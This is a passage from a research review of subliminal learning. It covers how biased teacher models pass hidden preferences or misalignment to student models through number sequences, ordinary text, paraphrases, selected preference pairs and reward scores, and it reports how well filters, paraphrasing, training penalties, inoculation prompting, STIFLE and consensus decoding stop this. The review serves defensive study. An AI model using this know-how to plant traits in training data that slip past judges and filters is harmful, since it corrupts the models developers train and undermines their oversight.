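The tenth defence is a classifier trained on labelled examples of clean data and of all four planted traits, which a real defender could not expect to have. It identified the right source only 30% to 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers deleted every example it did not class as clean and trained GPT-4.1 mini on the rest. The rate for Catholicism fell from 66% to 34%, for Reagan from 76% to 56%, for the United Kingdom from 46% to 36%, and for Stalin from 65% to zero.

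Stalin is the only case in these tests where a data filter eliminated a strongly transmitted trait. The classifier was best at recognising the Stalin data, so it may have removed the examples that transmitted the trait. But it left only 9,346 examples, and students generally acquire less of a trait from less data. Size alone is not an obvious explanation, since the United Kingdom dataset shrank to 4,266 examples and still transmitted its trait. A student trained on 9,346 randomly chosen pro-Stalin examples would show how much of the drop came from the smaller dataset.

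### Trait rates after filtering and paraphrasing

A defence should be judged by how much of the trait still reaches the students, which detection rates don't measure. Draganov and colleagues trained all four main students on each of the four Gemma-3 datasets under six conditions: random removal, the four filters above, and a paraphrasing defence in which GPT-5.1-mini reworded every answer. The table shows averages over the 16 combinations of student and trait. The residual fractions are calculated from the undefended average of 50.7% and the clean average of 0.25%.

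| Condition | Average trait rate | Residual fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Random 10% removed | 55.7% | 110% |
| Basic word frequency | 51.6% | 102% |
| Informed word frequency | 52.8% | 104% |
| Basic judge | 53.3% | 105% |
| Informed judge | 47.7% | 94% |
| Paraphrasing | 35.9% | 71% |

Removing a tenth of the data at random is unlikely to strengthen a trait, so the 110% in the first row roughly shows how far chance can move these averages. Using the random-removal students as the denominator instead, since they went through the same deletion and retraining, gives a residual fraction of 86% for the informed judge and 64% for paraphrasing. On either basis, paraphrasing stopped about a third of the transmission, the informed judge stopped little, and the other three filters stopped almost nothing.

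Individual cases vary widely around the averages. The next table shows six of them, with rates in per cent and undefended students as the denominator.

| Planted favourite and student | Clean | Undefended | Random removal | Informed judge | Paraphrasing | Residual fraction, judge | Residual fraction, paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan, GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 76 | 78 | 68 | 24 | 89% | 32% |
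| Catholicism, GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 66 | 66 | 46 | 32 | 70% | 48% |
| Catholicism, GPT-4.1 | 2 | 80 | 64 | 66 | 44 | 82% | 54% |
| Reagan, Gemma-3 | 0 | 92 | 98 | 96 | 70 | 104% | 76% |
| United Kingdom, GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 46 | 36 | 32 | 52 | 70% | 113% |
| United Kingdom, OLMo-2 | 0 | 10 | 32 | 18 | 22 | 180% | 220% |

Paraphrasing worked best for the Reagan trait with GPT-4.1 mini. The student named Reagan in 78% of its answers after random removal and 24% after paraphrasing, so less than a third of the transmission remained, whichever denominator one uses. Clean controls never named Reagan, so the student had still clearly acquired the trait after paraphrasing.

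For the same student and the United Kingdom, the rate was 52% after paraphrasing and 36% after random removal. The residual fraction is 113% with undefended students as the denominator and 144% with random removal. These figures do not establish that paraphrasing strengthens the trait. A "neighbourhood" rate, which also accepts closely related answers (here, Ireland), fell from 52% after random removal to 40% after paraphrasing. Any answer that names the United Kingdom counts towards both rates, so the neighbourhood rate could not be the lower of the two on the same set of answers. The two rates probably come from separate samples, and chance can evidently separate them by 12 points or more, which is not much less than the 16-point rise from 36% to 52%.

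The measured effect of a defence can depend heavily on the baseline, as it does for OLMo-2. The undefended student named the United Kingdom in only 10% of its answers. Paraphrasing appears to have more than doubled the trait relative to that figure, but to have reduced it by almost a third relative to the 32% measured after random removal.

The result can also depend on which answers are counted. After paraphrasing, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism in 44% of answers, which gives a residual fraction of 54%. The neighbourhood rate, which also includes Christianity and Eastern Orthodoxy, was 74%, compared with 84% for the undefended student and 2% for the clean control, so by that measure 88% of the transmission remained. Paraphrasing may have made the preference less specifically Catholic without making it much weaker, and counting only the word "Catholic" would overstate the defence's effect.

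So much of the trait may survive paraphrasing because paraphrasing changes the wording but keeps the choice of content. When a prompt asked for three things people often forget for a party, the pro-UK teacher wrote "Ice. Bin liners. Extension cords." The paraphrase turned the bin liners into trash bags but kept all three items. Asked for two examples of a liquid, the same teacher answered "Tea. Rain.", and any faithful rewording would still be about tea and rain. The answers in this dataset are also so short that there is often little wording to change. Results might differ for long answers, where the paraphraser has more to rewrite but the teacher's preference also has more chances to appear.

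Rewording the prompts is another option, but Yanagisawa and colleagues found that students still acquired the trait in many configurations when they tried it.

### When the biased teacher does the paraphrasing

In the tests above, the teacher chose the content and a model without the planted trait chose the words. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reversed these roles. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 sentences on subjects unrelated to animals, such as microscopes. A GPT-4.1 nano teacher with a system prompt about its love of a particular animal then paraphrased each sentence about 15 times. The teacher was told to preserve the meaning exactly.

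A judge model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or below or contained a word connected with the animal. A second judge rejected only about 2% of the paraphrases that the first had accepted. The student, a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, trained on 10,000 paraphrases. The clean control trained on paraphrases that GPT-4.1 nano wrote without the animal prompt.

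The dolphin teacher's student named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the clean control, and the eagle teacher's student named eagles 11.1 points more often. The differences were much smaller for owls (3.6 points), elephants (2.6) and wolves (2.1), and the owl difference was not statistically significant. Each condition had only one student, so the small differences for elephants and wolves need replication, but those for dolphins and eagles are large enough to take seriously.

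Gisler and colleagues also had each teacher paraphrase sentences that insulted its favourite animal, such as a claim that dolphins are vicious bullies. The dolphin teacher's student still named dolphins 18.1 percentage points more often than the control, and for eagles the difference was 12.8 points. The clean control was trained on equally hostile sentences and named dolphins about as often as the untrained model did (34.4% and 31.8%), so frequent mentions of dolphins do not explain the difference. The teachers are also unlikely to have softened the insults. Among the examples that the second judge flagged, the researchers found seven softened or reversed sentences about dolphins and two about eagles, or 0.3% and 0.1% of the accepted paraphrases they had checked.

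In this experiment, the teacher's paraphrases are the carrier data, like the number sequences in the owl experiment, and the student shares the teacher's base model, so it does not test paraphrasing as a defence. A paraphrase by an unrelated trusted model would replace the teacher's wording and remove whatever that wording carried. Gisler and colleagues do show that a developer should not use a suspect model to clean up data, even when every sentence comes from a reliable source and keeps its meaning. Draganov and colleagues' results show that replacing the wording is not enough if the suspect model chose the content.

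### Fresh answers from a trusted model

If both content and wording can carry a trait, a stronger defence would be to keep only the prompts and have a trusted model answer them from scratch. Neither *Phantom Transfer* nor the paraphrase experiment tests this defence. The closest comparison is the clean controls in *Phantom Transfer*, which are students trained on answers to the same pool of prompts from a teacher without the planted preference. The controls trained on Gemma-3's answers named the favourites in 0.25% of answers on average, and in no more than 2% for any combination of student and favourite.

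A trusted model's answers would probably do about as well, but the teacher's influence on the prompts could make a difference. The filter removes some of the biased teacher's answers together with their prompts, so which prompts remain depends partly on the teacher. In some datasets the teacher also writes the prompts. A proper test would therefore use the prompts that remain after filtering and compare the students with clean controls. Replacing the teacher's answers would also normally lower their quality, since developers usually choose a teacher because its answers are better than those available elsewhere.

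An untrusted model can give students a trait by choosing which examples to keep, even when a trustworthy author wrote them. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues used existing preference data, in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer. They gave a model a trait through its system prompt and had it choose a subset of the pairs. Students trained on the subset acquired preferences and personas, or answered in a language that did not appear in the data. Long and Paulo's experiment with random numbers also showed that the choice of examples alone can create a trait. Replacing the answers would presumably remove the effect, but only if no biased model then selected among the new ones.

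### Number sequences rarely carry a trait to another family

In the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues, number sequences from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed the trait to a GPT-4.1 nano student but not to a Qwen2.5 student. Transfer between different GPT models also mostly failed, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which the researchers think began from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a partly trained model). Changing the model family therefore looked like an almost complete defence.

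Later experiments with more data or more students did find transfer between model families, but much less than between copies of the same model. Feng and colleagues trained two students on the same million number sequences, generated by a Qwen2.5-7B model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The other student, based on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, named them in a few per cent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training.

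Tang and colleagues trained thousands of small students and counted how many preferred the target animal more strongly than all of their clean controls did. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students passed this test, with a median rise of 35.3 percentage points among those that passed. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures and training data, 14% passed, with a median rise of 2.5 points. That 14% was 774 students, and chance would produce more than 229 only 5% of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain the effect. The 2.5-point median covers only the students that passed, so the typical student acquired even less.

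For pairs of Pythia models that shared neither their starting weights nor the order of their training data, the median rise among successful students was only 0.8 points, but the largest was 61.1. An average across many pairs can therefore hide a pair in which the trait transfers well.

Models within a family can also be partly compatible. Blank and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo-3-7B, one trained to follow instructions and one to reason at length. They took the steering vector for a trait from one version and tested whether it helped that version predict what the other had written when prompted to show the trait. It helped in both directions, though less for number sequences than for ordinary text. Vectors did not carry over consistently between different families. The study tested only prediction and trained no students, but its result is consistent with the exception that Cloud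 and colleagues found for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. A defender who relies on a change of model should check how the two models are related, because models with different product names may still be compatible.

### Ordinary text crosses more easily

Draganov and colleagues found strong transfer between model families with ordinary text. The table shows how often undefended students named the planted favourite, averaged over Catholicism, Reagan and the United Kingdom. GPT-4.1's pro-Stalin data had almost no effect on any student, perhaps because GPT-4.1 refused to adopt the persona, so the table leaves out Stalin.

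| Teacher | GPT-4.1 student | GPT-4.1 mini student | Gemma-3 student | OLMo-2 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 69% | 63% | 63% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93% | 41% | 18% | 45% |

Gemma-3's data affected GPT-4.1 slightly more than it affected Gemma-3 itself, but GPT-4.1's data affected GPT-4.1 far more than it affected any other student. For the two models that served as both teacher and student, the average is 78% when the teacher and student are the same model and 44% when they differ. Sharing a base model seems to help, but much of the trait transfers without it.

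Three more students also acquired the Gemma-3 teacher's preferences, from 20,000 examples each. Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96% of answers and Catholicism in 12%. Llama-3.1-8B named them in 74% and 40%, and Gemma-4-12B in 6% and 38%. Clean controls named neither. Gemma-4-12B, a newer model from the teacher's own family, named Reagan least often, so a shared model family is a poor guide to how much of a trait transfers. When half the data came from each of two biased teachers, GPT-4.1 mini still named the planted favourite in 22% to 44% of answers.

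Traits planted through selected preference data can also transfer across model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used Aden-Ali and colleagues' method to select preference pairs with OLMo-2-1B, then trained OLMo-2-1B and four other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on those pairs. The targeted traits were stronger in these students than in the initial models or in students trained on a random subset of the same data.

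### What explains the difference?

One explanation is that ordinary text carries meaning that any model can pick up, while number sequences mostly carry patterns peculiar to one model. GPT-4.1 associates tea and rain with Britain as much as Gemma-3 does, because both learned from similar human writing. A slight excess of some three-digit number may be associated with owls only in the model that produced it. Tang and colleagues found that such excesses can carry much of the signal. They replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in their order. Students of the same Pythia model still acquired 40% to 92% of the original preference, though in OLMo the figure was only 5% to 36%.

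Aden-Ali and colleagues describe mathematically how traces too weak to notice could add up. Their theory approximates the log-probability that a model gives response r to prompt p under system prompt s as an inner product of two vectors:

log Pr(r | s, p) ≈ ⟨ψ(p, r), φ(s)⟩

The vector φ(s) represents the behaviour that the system prompt produces, and ψ(p, r) represents the training example. Most examples have nothing to do with owls, but nearly all have a small positive or negative correlation with the owl prompt. Thousands of examples that correlate slightly in the same direction can have a large combined effect even though no single one reveals anything. This would explain why judges that read examples one at a time find so little. It would also explain transfer between model families if each example's correlation has roughly the same sign in different models, which is plausible for models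 trained on much the same text.

Several results support the idea that traits cross between model families through shared meaning. When Feng and colleagues used a stricter judge to remove examples with faintly Catholic vocabulary, the trait rate fell by about half. They also cite follow-up investigations by Casademunt and colleagues and by Conmy, which attribute the cross-family transfer in *Phantom Transfer* to subtle traces of meaning that human readers and judge models can often identify. The kind of prompt matters too, since a teacher has more opportunity to express a preference in a story than in a definition. Draganov and colleagues found that Gemma-3 named Catholicism in more than 50% of answers after training on 5,000 answers to open-ended prompts, but in fewer than 20% after training on as many answers to more constrained ones.

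A letter-counting experiment in *Beyond Owls* supports the same conclusion. The teacher, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with extra training in counting letters, answered 11,000 ordinary prompts. A student built on the same model improved at counting letters by 16.8 percentage points. A student from another family, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its clean control. Nemotron could learn the skill, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%. Ordinary text is therefore not always enough to carry a trait between families. A fondness for Catholicism affects a teacher's choice of words and ideas, but it is hard to see how skill at counting letters would leave a comparable trace in a recipe or a summary.

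One of Draganov and colleagues' experiments is harder to reconcile with this explanation. They used a steering vector to push a Gemma-3-4B teacher towards Catholicism or Stalin, and did not filter its answers. The text was openly partisan, and one answer about why people visit the zoo praised "the intricate beauty of God's creation". If only visible meaning mattered, this data should have been the most effective. Yet most students gave the planted answer or a close relative less than 20% of the time, and none exceeded 26%. The teacher was smaller and the datasets had only 10,000 examples, but 5,000 filtered answers to open-ended prompts had been enough to push the rate above 50%. The researchers call the result confusing. It means that a developer cannot judge how much of a trait will reach a student from how openly the data expresses it.

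## How much survives changes to the student's training?

A developer who cannot reliably clean the data can still change how the student learns from it. In the broadest test of this approach, penalizing the student for drifting from the base model early in training left about 6% of the transmission from number sequences and about 29% from worked mathematics. Both figures are very uncertain, and the same penalty did little in a small image classifier. Several other methods have suppressed animal preferences, but most work only if the developer knows the trait or has several datasets to compare.

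### What carries a preference?

Researchers have two main explanations of how a teacher's numbers carry a preference, and they have tested each one by removing the supposed carrier.

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, trace the preference to a small number of divergence tokens, which are tokens at positions where an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving teacher would make different predictions. When the researchers masked these tokens during training, most of the transmission disappeared. Their work also counts against token entanglement, an earlier explanation in which raising the probability of a certain number also raises the probability of "owl". Blank and colleagues report that students still acquired the preference when they trained only on tokens without such a link.

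Blank and colleagues themselves attribute the preference to a single steering vector, which the student learns from the teacher's data. They tested both the teacher vector and the student vector, which is the average shift in activations that fine-tuning causes. First, they left the owl prompt in place but removed the teacher vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers. Students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference. Second, they trained students as usual and then, while the students answered questions, reset their activations along the student vector to the base model's level:

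h′ = h − (h·u)u + (h₀·u)u

Here h is the student's activation, h₀ is the base model's activation on the same input, and u is the student vector scaled to length 1. Resetting a single layer removed more than half of the preference. The rest may lie in other layers or other directions.

The two explanations are compatible. A small shift in a teacher's activations will mostly change its prediction where two tokens were nearly tied, which is where differently biased teachers diverge. Both tests depend on knowing the trait, because the researchers needed the owl prompt to find the tokens or the direction. They are good tests of how subliminal learning works, but a developer who does not know what the teacher prefers could not use them as defences.

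Blank and colleagues also found that the student did not learn the vector under plain stochastic gradient descent. A few LoRA parameters had gradients so large that they outweighed the small, consistent push towards the vector. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, scales each parameter's step separately, which lets that push accumulate. Changing the optimiser does not always prevent transfer, however. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) transmitted traits from steered teachers with plain gradient descent after a sufficient search for training settings.

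### Limiting movement along a known direction

A developer who does know the trait can let the student train normally and penalise only movement towards that trait. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, base such a penalty on what they call the preference gap of a training example:

G(p, r) = log P(r | trait prompt, p) − average of log P(r | neutral prompt, p)

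The gap is positive if the trait prompt makes answer r to prompt p more likely. If the trait-carrying teacher wrote r, the expected gap is an average of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences between the teacher's answer distributions with and without the trait prompt. A KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is never negative. The average gap across the dataset should therefore be positive, although the gap for a single answer can be negative.

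The lean is hard to see in a single example. At the start of training, the correlation between an example's gap and its immediate effect on the student was only 0.05 to 0.27. But when the researchers sorted the data into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and its student's total drift was 0.77 to 0.85.

Their defence measures the drift, δ, from the probabilities that the student gives to a fixed set of test answers, and adds this penalty to the training loss:

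λ [max(0, δ − τ_high)² + max(0, τ_low − δ)²]

The penalty is zero between the two limits, so training there proceeds as normal. In students trained on a misaligned teacher's numbers, the defence lowered the rate of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the number task. The main comparison uses the base model instead of clean controls, but the residual fraction is at most 22% (6.45/29.55), because subtracting the same clean rate from both figures could only make it smaller.

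A student may still acquire the trait in a way that δ does not detect. Liu and colleagues mention BLOCK-EM, an earlier method that constrained selected internal features. It suppressed misaligned behaviour at first, but the behaviour later returned, possibly through other pathways. A test of such a defence should therefore measure the student's answers as well as its drift, and continue well after the drift levels off.

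### A penalty on early drift

Yanagisawa and colleagues tested a penalty that does not require any knowledge of the trait. Their method, liminal training, holds the student close to the base model early in training and then gradually releases it. The loss at time t, which runs from 0 to 1 over the course of training, is:

L(t) = L_CE + λ(t) T² Σₖ KL(q₀ₖ ‖ qₖ)

L_CE is the ordinary loss for predicting the teacher's text. At each token k of the teacher's answer, q₀ₖ and qₖ are the next-token probabilities of the base model and the student. The temperature T, set to 2, flattens both distributions so that less likely tokens count for more. In the main experiments, students made three passes through the data. The weight λ(t) was 1 for the first pass and then fell linearly to zero as 1.5(1 − t). With LoRA, the penalty doesn't require a second copy of the model, because switching off the added weights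 gives the base model's probabilities.

The researchers trained five models with three seeds each. In one setting, students trained on 7,500 number sequences from teachers given one of 12 favourite animals. In the other, they trained on up to 1,024 worked solutions to problems from GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics questions, from teachers given one of eight favourite animals. The table gives the average change from the base model, in percentage points, in the probability of naming the planted animal. The residual fractions are calculated from these changes.

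| Carrier data | Student | Clean | Undefended | Defended | Residual fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.1 | No transmission |
| Numbers | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0 | +3.4 | +0.1 | 3% |
| Numbers | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | +9.1 | +0.1 | 1% |
| Numbers | Llama 3 8B | 0.0 | +0.8 | +0.3 | 38% |
| Numbers | Gemma 3 4B | 0.0 | +2.2 | +0.5 | 23% |
| Numbers | **Average** | +0.03 | +3.0 | +0.2 | **6%** |
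| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.12 | +1.07 | +0.03 | 13% |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-3B | −0.75 | +1.03 | −0.11 | 36% |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | +0.01 | +0.32 | −0.14 | −48% |
| Mathematics | Llama 3 8B | +0.03 | +0.86 | +0.32 | 35% |
| Mathematics | Gemma 3 4B | −0.04 | +13.32 | +4.14 | 31% |
| Mathematics | **Average** | −0.17 | +3.32 | +0.85 | **29%** |

One model dominates each average. Qwen2.5-7B accounts for most of the transmission through numbers, and Gemma for most of the transmission through mathematics. Leaving out Qwen2.5-7B raises the residual fraction for numbers from 6% to 15%.

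The published margins for the averages on numbers are ±1.6 points for undefended students and ±0.1 for defended students. On mathematics they are ±2.50 and ±0.83. Varying both averages within these margins gives residual fractions from about 2% to 20% for numbers and from about 3% to 187% for mathematics. Yanagisawa and colleagues label the margins as 95% confidence intervals, but each margin matches one standard error. On mathematics, for example, the five undefended averages have a standard deviation of 5.6 points, and 5.6/√5 is 2.5. With five models, a true 95% interval is about 2.8 times as wide. It would include zero for the undefended students in both settings, so the averages cannot set an upper limit on the residual fraction for models in general.

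Individual cases with strong transmission are more informative, and they show that the penalty's effect varies by setting. The probability that Qwen2.5-3B would name the eagle was 0.4% for clean controls, 51.6% for undefended students and 0.5% for defended ones. For Qwen2.5-7B and pandas, the figures were 17.0%, 59.1% and 15.9%. The penalty stopped almost all transmission in both cases. With mathematics from a wolf-loving teacher, however, Gemma's figures were 2.7%, 56.6% and 23.2%, a residual fraction of 38%.

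The penalty slightly reduced the students' average improvement on GSM8K, from 23.0 percentage points without the defence to 22.2 with it. The reduction was largest for Llama, which improved by 27.5 points instead of 34.8.

The researchers describe their figures in one place as averages over checkpoints during training and in another as values at the end, so it is unclear when they measured the trait. This could matter for a penalty that fades to zero, because a defence that only delayed the trait would look better on an average over training than at the end. For number sequences, the probabilities of most defended students stayed close to the base model's throughout, which suggests the defences did more than delay the trait. A simple check would be to train the students for another epoch without the penalty and measure them again.

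### Timing, strength and alternatives

In *Liminal Training*, an earlier workshop paper from 2025, two small Qwen models acquired most of the trait in a sudden rise during the first 10 to 20 training steps. This would explain why early stopping failed for Yanagisawa and colleagues, who stopped training when the loss on held-out data levelled off, usually near the end of the first epoch. The student had already acquired the trait by then.

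The researchers also compared schedules for the penalty. In the clearest comparison, GPT-4.1 nano wrote solutions to GSM8K problems in French, and Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on them. The researchers then asked the student questions in English. Because the French is visible in the training data, this experiment tests whether a penalty can separate a style from a skill, not whether it stops a hidden signal.

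| Penalty | Answers in French | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| First epoch only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Full strength, then fading (the main schedule) | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| Rising from zero | 4.3% | 41.2% |
| Last epoch only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

The base model had a French rate of 5.5% and a mathematics accuracy of 29.3%, so the main schedule prevented any measurable shift to French and kept about three quarters of the improvement in mathematics. The French rates are averages over training, so the last row includes the epochs before the penalty began and probably makes a late penalty look worse than it would at the end of training. The lower accuracy with late and constant penalties is a stronger reason to apply the penalty early. In the animal experiments, weakening a constant penalty restored most of the skill before it let through most of the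 trait.

The study also tested two alternatives on mathematics, with three animals for each model. In prompt paraphrasing, the researchers replaced the standard instructions for each problem with one of 5,184 versions written by GPT-5, chosen at random, and left the teacher's solutions unchanged. Students still acquired the trait in many cases. In layer freezing, the researchers kept some of the student's layers fixed during fine-tuning, because Schrodi and colleagues had found that early layers are important for transmission. This only partly reduced the trait, and the student learned less mathematics when more layers were frozen.

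Limiting how much a student changes does not always help. Feng and colleagues found that some ways of keeping a student near its starting point make transmission stronger, so a developer has to test the particular penalty it plans to use.

### The same penalty on a digit classifier

Kitkana and Arora applied liminal training to the small digit classifier in which a student learns to read digits by matching three spare outputs on random noise. They used the workshop version, with the penalty at full strength for the first of five epochs and then fading to zero. Over 100 seeds, defended students classified 49.0% of digits correctly, compared with 55.3% for undefended students. If the clean rate is the 10% expected from guessing, the residual fraction is 39.0/45.3, or 86%. The standard deviation was about 10 points in each group, so the standard error of each average was about 1 point, and the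 6.3-point difference reflects a real but small effect of the penalty.

In this case, the penalty only delayed the trait. The student's digit reading improved more slowly while the penalty was strong, then faster as it faded, and ended up almost at the level it would have reached without the penalty.

The one change that stopped the transmission was removing the part of each training step that improved digit reading. The student still learned the spare outputs as well as before. This is not a practical defence, though, because the researchers needed 10,000 labelled digits to calculate the part to remove, and those digits amount to a complete description of the trait.

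Differences between the classifier and the language models could explain the failure. The classifier's student trains only on the teacher's spare outputs, with their full probabilities, so the same strong signal still pulls it towards the teacher once the penalty fades. A language model trained on filtered text receives a noisier signal, and after the first epoch it may have little left to learn from the numbers. If this explanation is right, liminal training should work less well when students match a teacher's full probabilities or train for much longer. Experimenters can test both predictions.

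### Adding the trait to the prompt

In inoculation prompting, the developer uses the system prompt of every training example to request the unwanted trait, then uses the student without that prompt. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so there is less pressure during training to change the model's general behaviour.

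With the teacher's exact prompt, the argument is precise. An owl-loving teacher is the base model plus the owl prompt. A student that trains with the same prompt starts out as the same model, so the teacher's answers are what it would have written itself. The average training signal is then zero:

Σ P(r) ∇ log P(r) = ∇ Σ P(r) = ∇ 1 = 0

The sums run over all possible answers r. Filtering and the limited number of samples leave a small signal, but there is no strong reason to expect it to favour owls.

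Tan and colleagues trained students on about 30,000 number sequences from an owl-loving GPT-4.1. The untrained model named the owl in about 10% of its answers, and an undefended student did so in 25%. Adding the teacher's prompt to the training examples prevented the rise, and so did the shorter "You really love owls". A prompt about hating owls also worked, but one about loving birds did not. The researchers conclude that the student may be learning to give the word "owl" more prominence, largely regardless of whether the attitude is love or hate.

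Inoculation does more than make the system prompt differ between training and testing. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* that two earlier studies found this difference alone can make a trait disappear. If that were all inoculation did, the prompt about birds should have worked as well.

Tan and colleagues call these results preliminary. The effect without a defence was only 15 points, and they plot the rates for inoculated students without listing them, so the exact fraction that remains can't be calculated. Inoculation may also hide a trait without removing it. In the same study, models inoculated against a different trait behaved normally by default but showed it again when given a prompt similar to the inoculation prompt. A test of inoculation should therefore include such prompts. The method also requires a good guess at the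 trait. A developer who suspected a fondness for birds in general would not have prevented the student from acquiring a fondness for owls.

### Comparing several datasets

Egan and colleagues try to find a trait that nobody has named. Their method, STIFLE, requires several datasets on different tasks from the same teacher. The developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each dataset and compares the resulting changes in the weights. Any hidden trait in the teacher should contribute about the same amount to every change, while the contribution of the skills will vary from task to task.

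Suppose that three changes measure 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in the direction of the trait and 2, 5 and 8 in the direction of some skill. The averages are 1 and 5, so the average change mostly reflects the skill. Dividing each average by its variance gives about 150 for the trait and 0.8 for the skill, and the trait now stands out. STIFLE does this for all directions at once:

û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

Here Δ̄ is the average change and S is the covariance matrix across datasets. The researchers prove that û is close to the trait direction if the trait is much more consistent than any skill, its strength does not vary with the skills, and the datasets are diverse enough.

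To remove the trait from a student whose weights have changed by Δ, the developer subtracts part of the change:

θ(α) = θ_base + Δ − α(Δ·û)û

At α = 1, this removes the whole component along û. Much larger values push the model far in the opposite direction. At α of roughly 5 to 8, the student mentioned the animal even when answering unrelated questions such as "What is the capital of France?", so a developer who did not know the trait could discover it from the answers.

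The test used Qwen2.5-7B, nine animals and ten tasks, including lists of minerals, news summaries and reasoning about everyday situations. For each task, the researchers estimated û from the other nine tasks and applied it to the student trained on that task. They report that in every case some value of α between 0 and 1 removed the animal preference without harming performance on the task.

That result depends on choosing α well. The proposed procedure identifies the trait with a large α, uses questions written to test for it, and then picks the smallest α at which those questions no longer detect it. STIFLE can therefore find a trait without labels, but a developer needs a test for that trait to set the removal strength. Choosing α on the same questions that measure success will also make the defence look better than it is. A fair test would set α with one group of questions and measure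 the residual transmission with another, or fix α = 1 in advance.

The experiment also suits the method, because every teacher had the same system prompt for all ten tasks. A trait that appears only in some circumstances might not be consistent enough to find. STIFLE always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait.

Egan and colleagues state that all earlier defences require knowledge of the trait, but liminal training does not. Consensus decoding, which Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) describe in *Defense via Consensus*, does not require it either, but it does need datasets for the same task from different sources. The developer fine-tunes a separate model on each dataset, has these models jointly write new answers to the original prompts, and trains a fresh student on those answers.

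The researchers combine the models' probabilities for each token using a base-relative rule. It accepts a change from the base model only if all the trained models move in the same direction, and then takes the smallest change. Suppose the base model gives "panda" a probability of 10% at some point, a model trained on the first source gives it 40%, and a model trained on the second gives it 10%. The rule returns 10%, whereas an average would return 25% and preserve half of the increase. If both trained models had raised a token from 1% to 80% or more, the rule would keep at least 80%. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

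In the experiment on subliminal learning, two datasets were used to train Qwen3-8B to end its answers with a joke. One also contained numbers from a panda-loving teacher, and the other contained numbers from an eagle-loving teacher. The final student kept the joke marker in 86% of its answers. Its preferences for the two animals exceeded the base model's by a total of 0.55 percentage points, compared with 1.56 points when the models answered jointly without a student. Because both figures are measured against the base model, they include any drift. The paper shows the undefended rates only in a chart.

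Narang and colleagues also tried the decoding rule on larger models with prompted preferences. The rule reduced the excess from 64–75% to 2.3% in GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and from 34–41% to 1.5% in Kimi K2.6, leaving about 3% to 4% of the original preference. These results show that the rule can remove nearly all of a preference from jointly written answers, but they do not measure transmission because no students were trained in this part.

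STIFLE removes what all the datasets have in common, while consensus decoding keeps it. Consensus decoding would therefore preserve the owl preference if every supplier had used the same owl-loving teacher. STIFLE could miss the preference if only one of several suppliers had used that teacher, because the preference would then vary between datasets. A developer would need to know how the datasets were related before choosing between the two defences.

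### Learning from a judge's scores

All the students so far learned to imitate text. In reinforcement learning, a student writes its own answers and learns from the scores they receive. Kim and Choi found that a trait can pass to a student through these scores, even though the student never sees any text from the scoring model.

Their students, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or numbers. A judge made from the same base model, with a preference for one animal, scored each list by how likely it would have been to write the list itself. For every prompt, the student made eight attempts, and the training method turned each score into a relative one:

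advantage = (score − average of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

The student then became more likely to write lists that had a positive advantage. If elephant-loving and tiger-loving judges rank the same eight lists differently, their students learn different things.

The researchers ran 48 experiments, covering two students, two kinds of judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. Each experiment used 8 to 28 matched pairs of students whose judges preferred different animals. The researchers excluded two experiments because too few of the students' lists were valid. Of the other 46, 17 showed transmission at a 5% false-discovery rate, meaning about one in twenty such findings should be false. The effects were small. In the strongest, the ratio of the two animal names' probabilities differed between paired students by a factor of about 1.18. The researchers also checked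 sampled answers in 12 experiments and found a shift in two, neither of which would be convincing after correcting for the number of tests.

The judges' preferences showed up in superficial features. With invented words, judges favoured letters from their animal's name. With numbers, they slightly preferred larger or smaller values depending on the animal, and a judge told to hate an animal had largely the same numerical preference as one told to love it. This fits the finding that a prompt about hating owls can inoculate a student against loving them.

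To confirm that the scores carried the trait, Kim and Choi had both judges score every list. They split the reward into the average of the two scores and half the difference between them. In the two experiments where they removed the difference, the trait was no longer transmitted, although the students still changed as much overall. Removing the difference is a convincing test of the cause but a poor defence, because it requires a second judge with a suitable contrasting preference.

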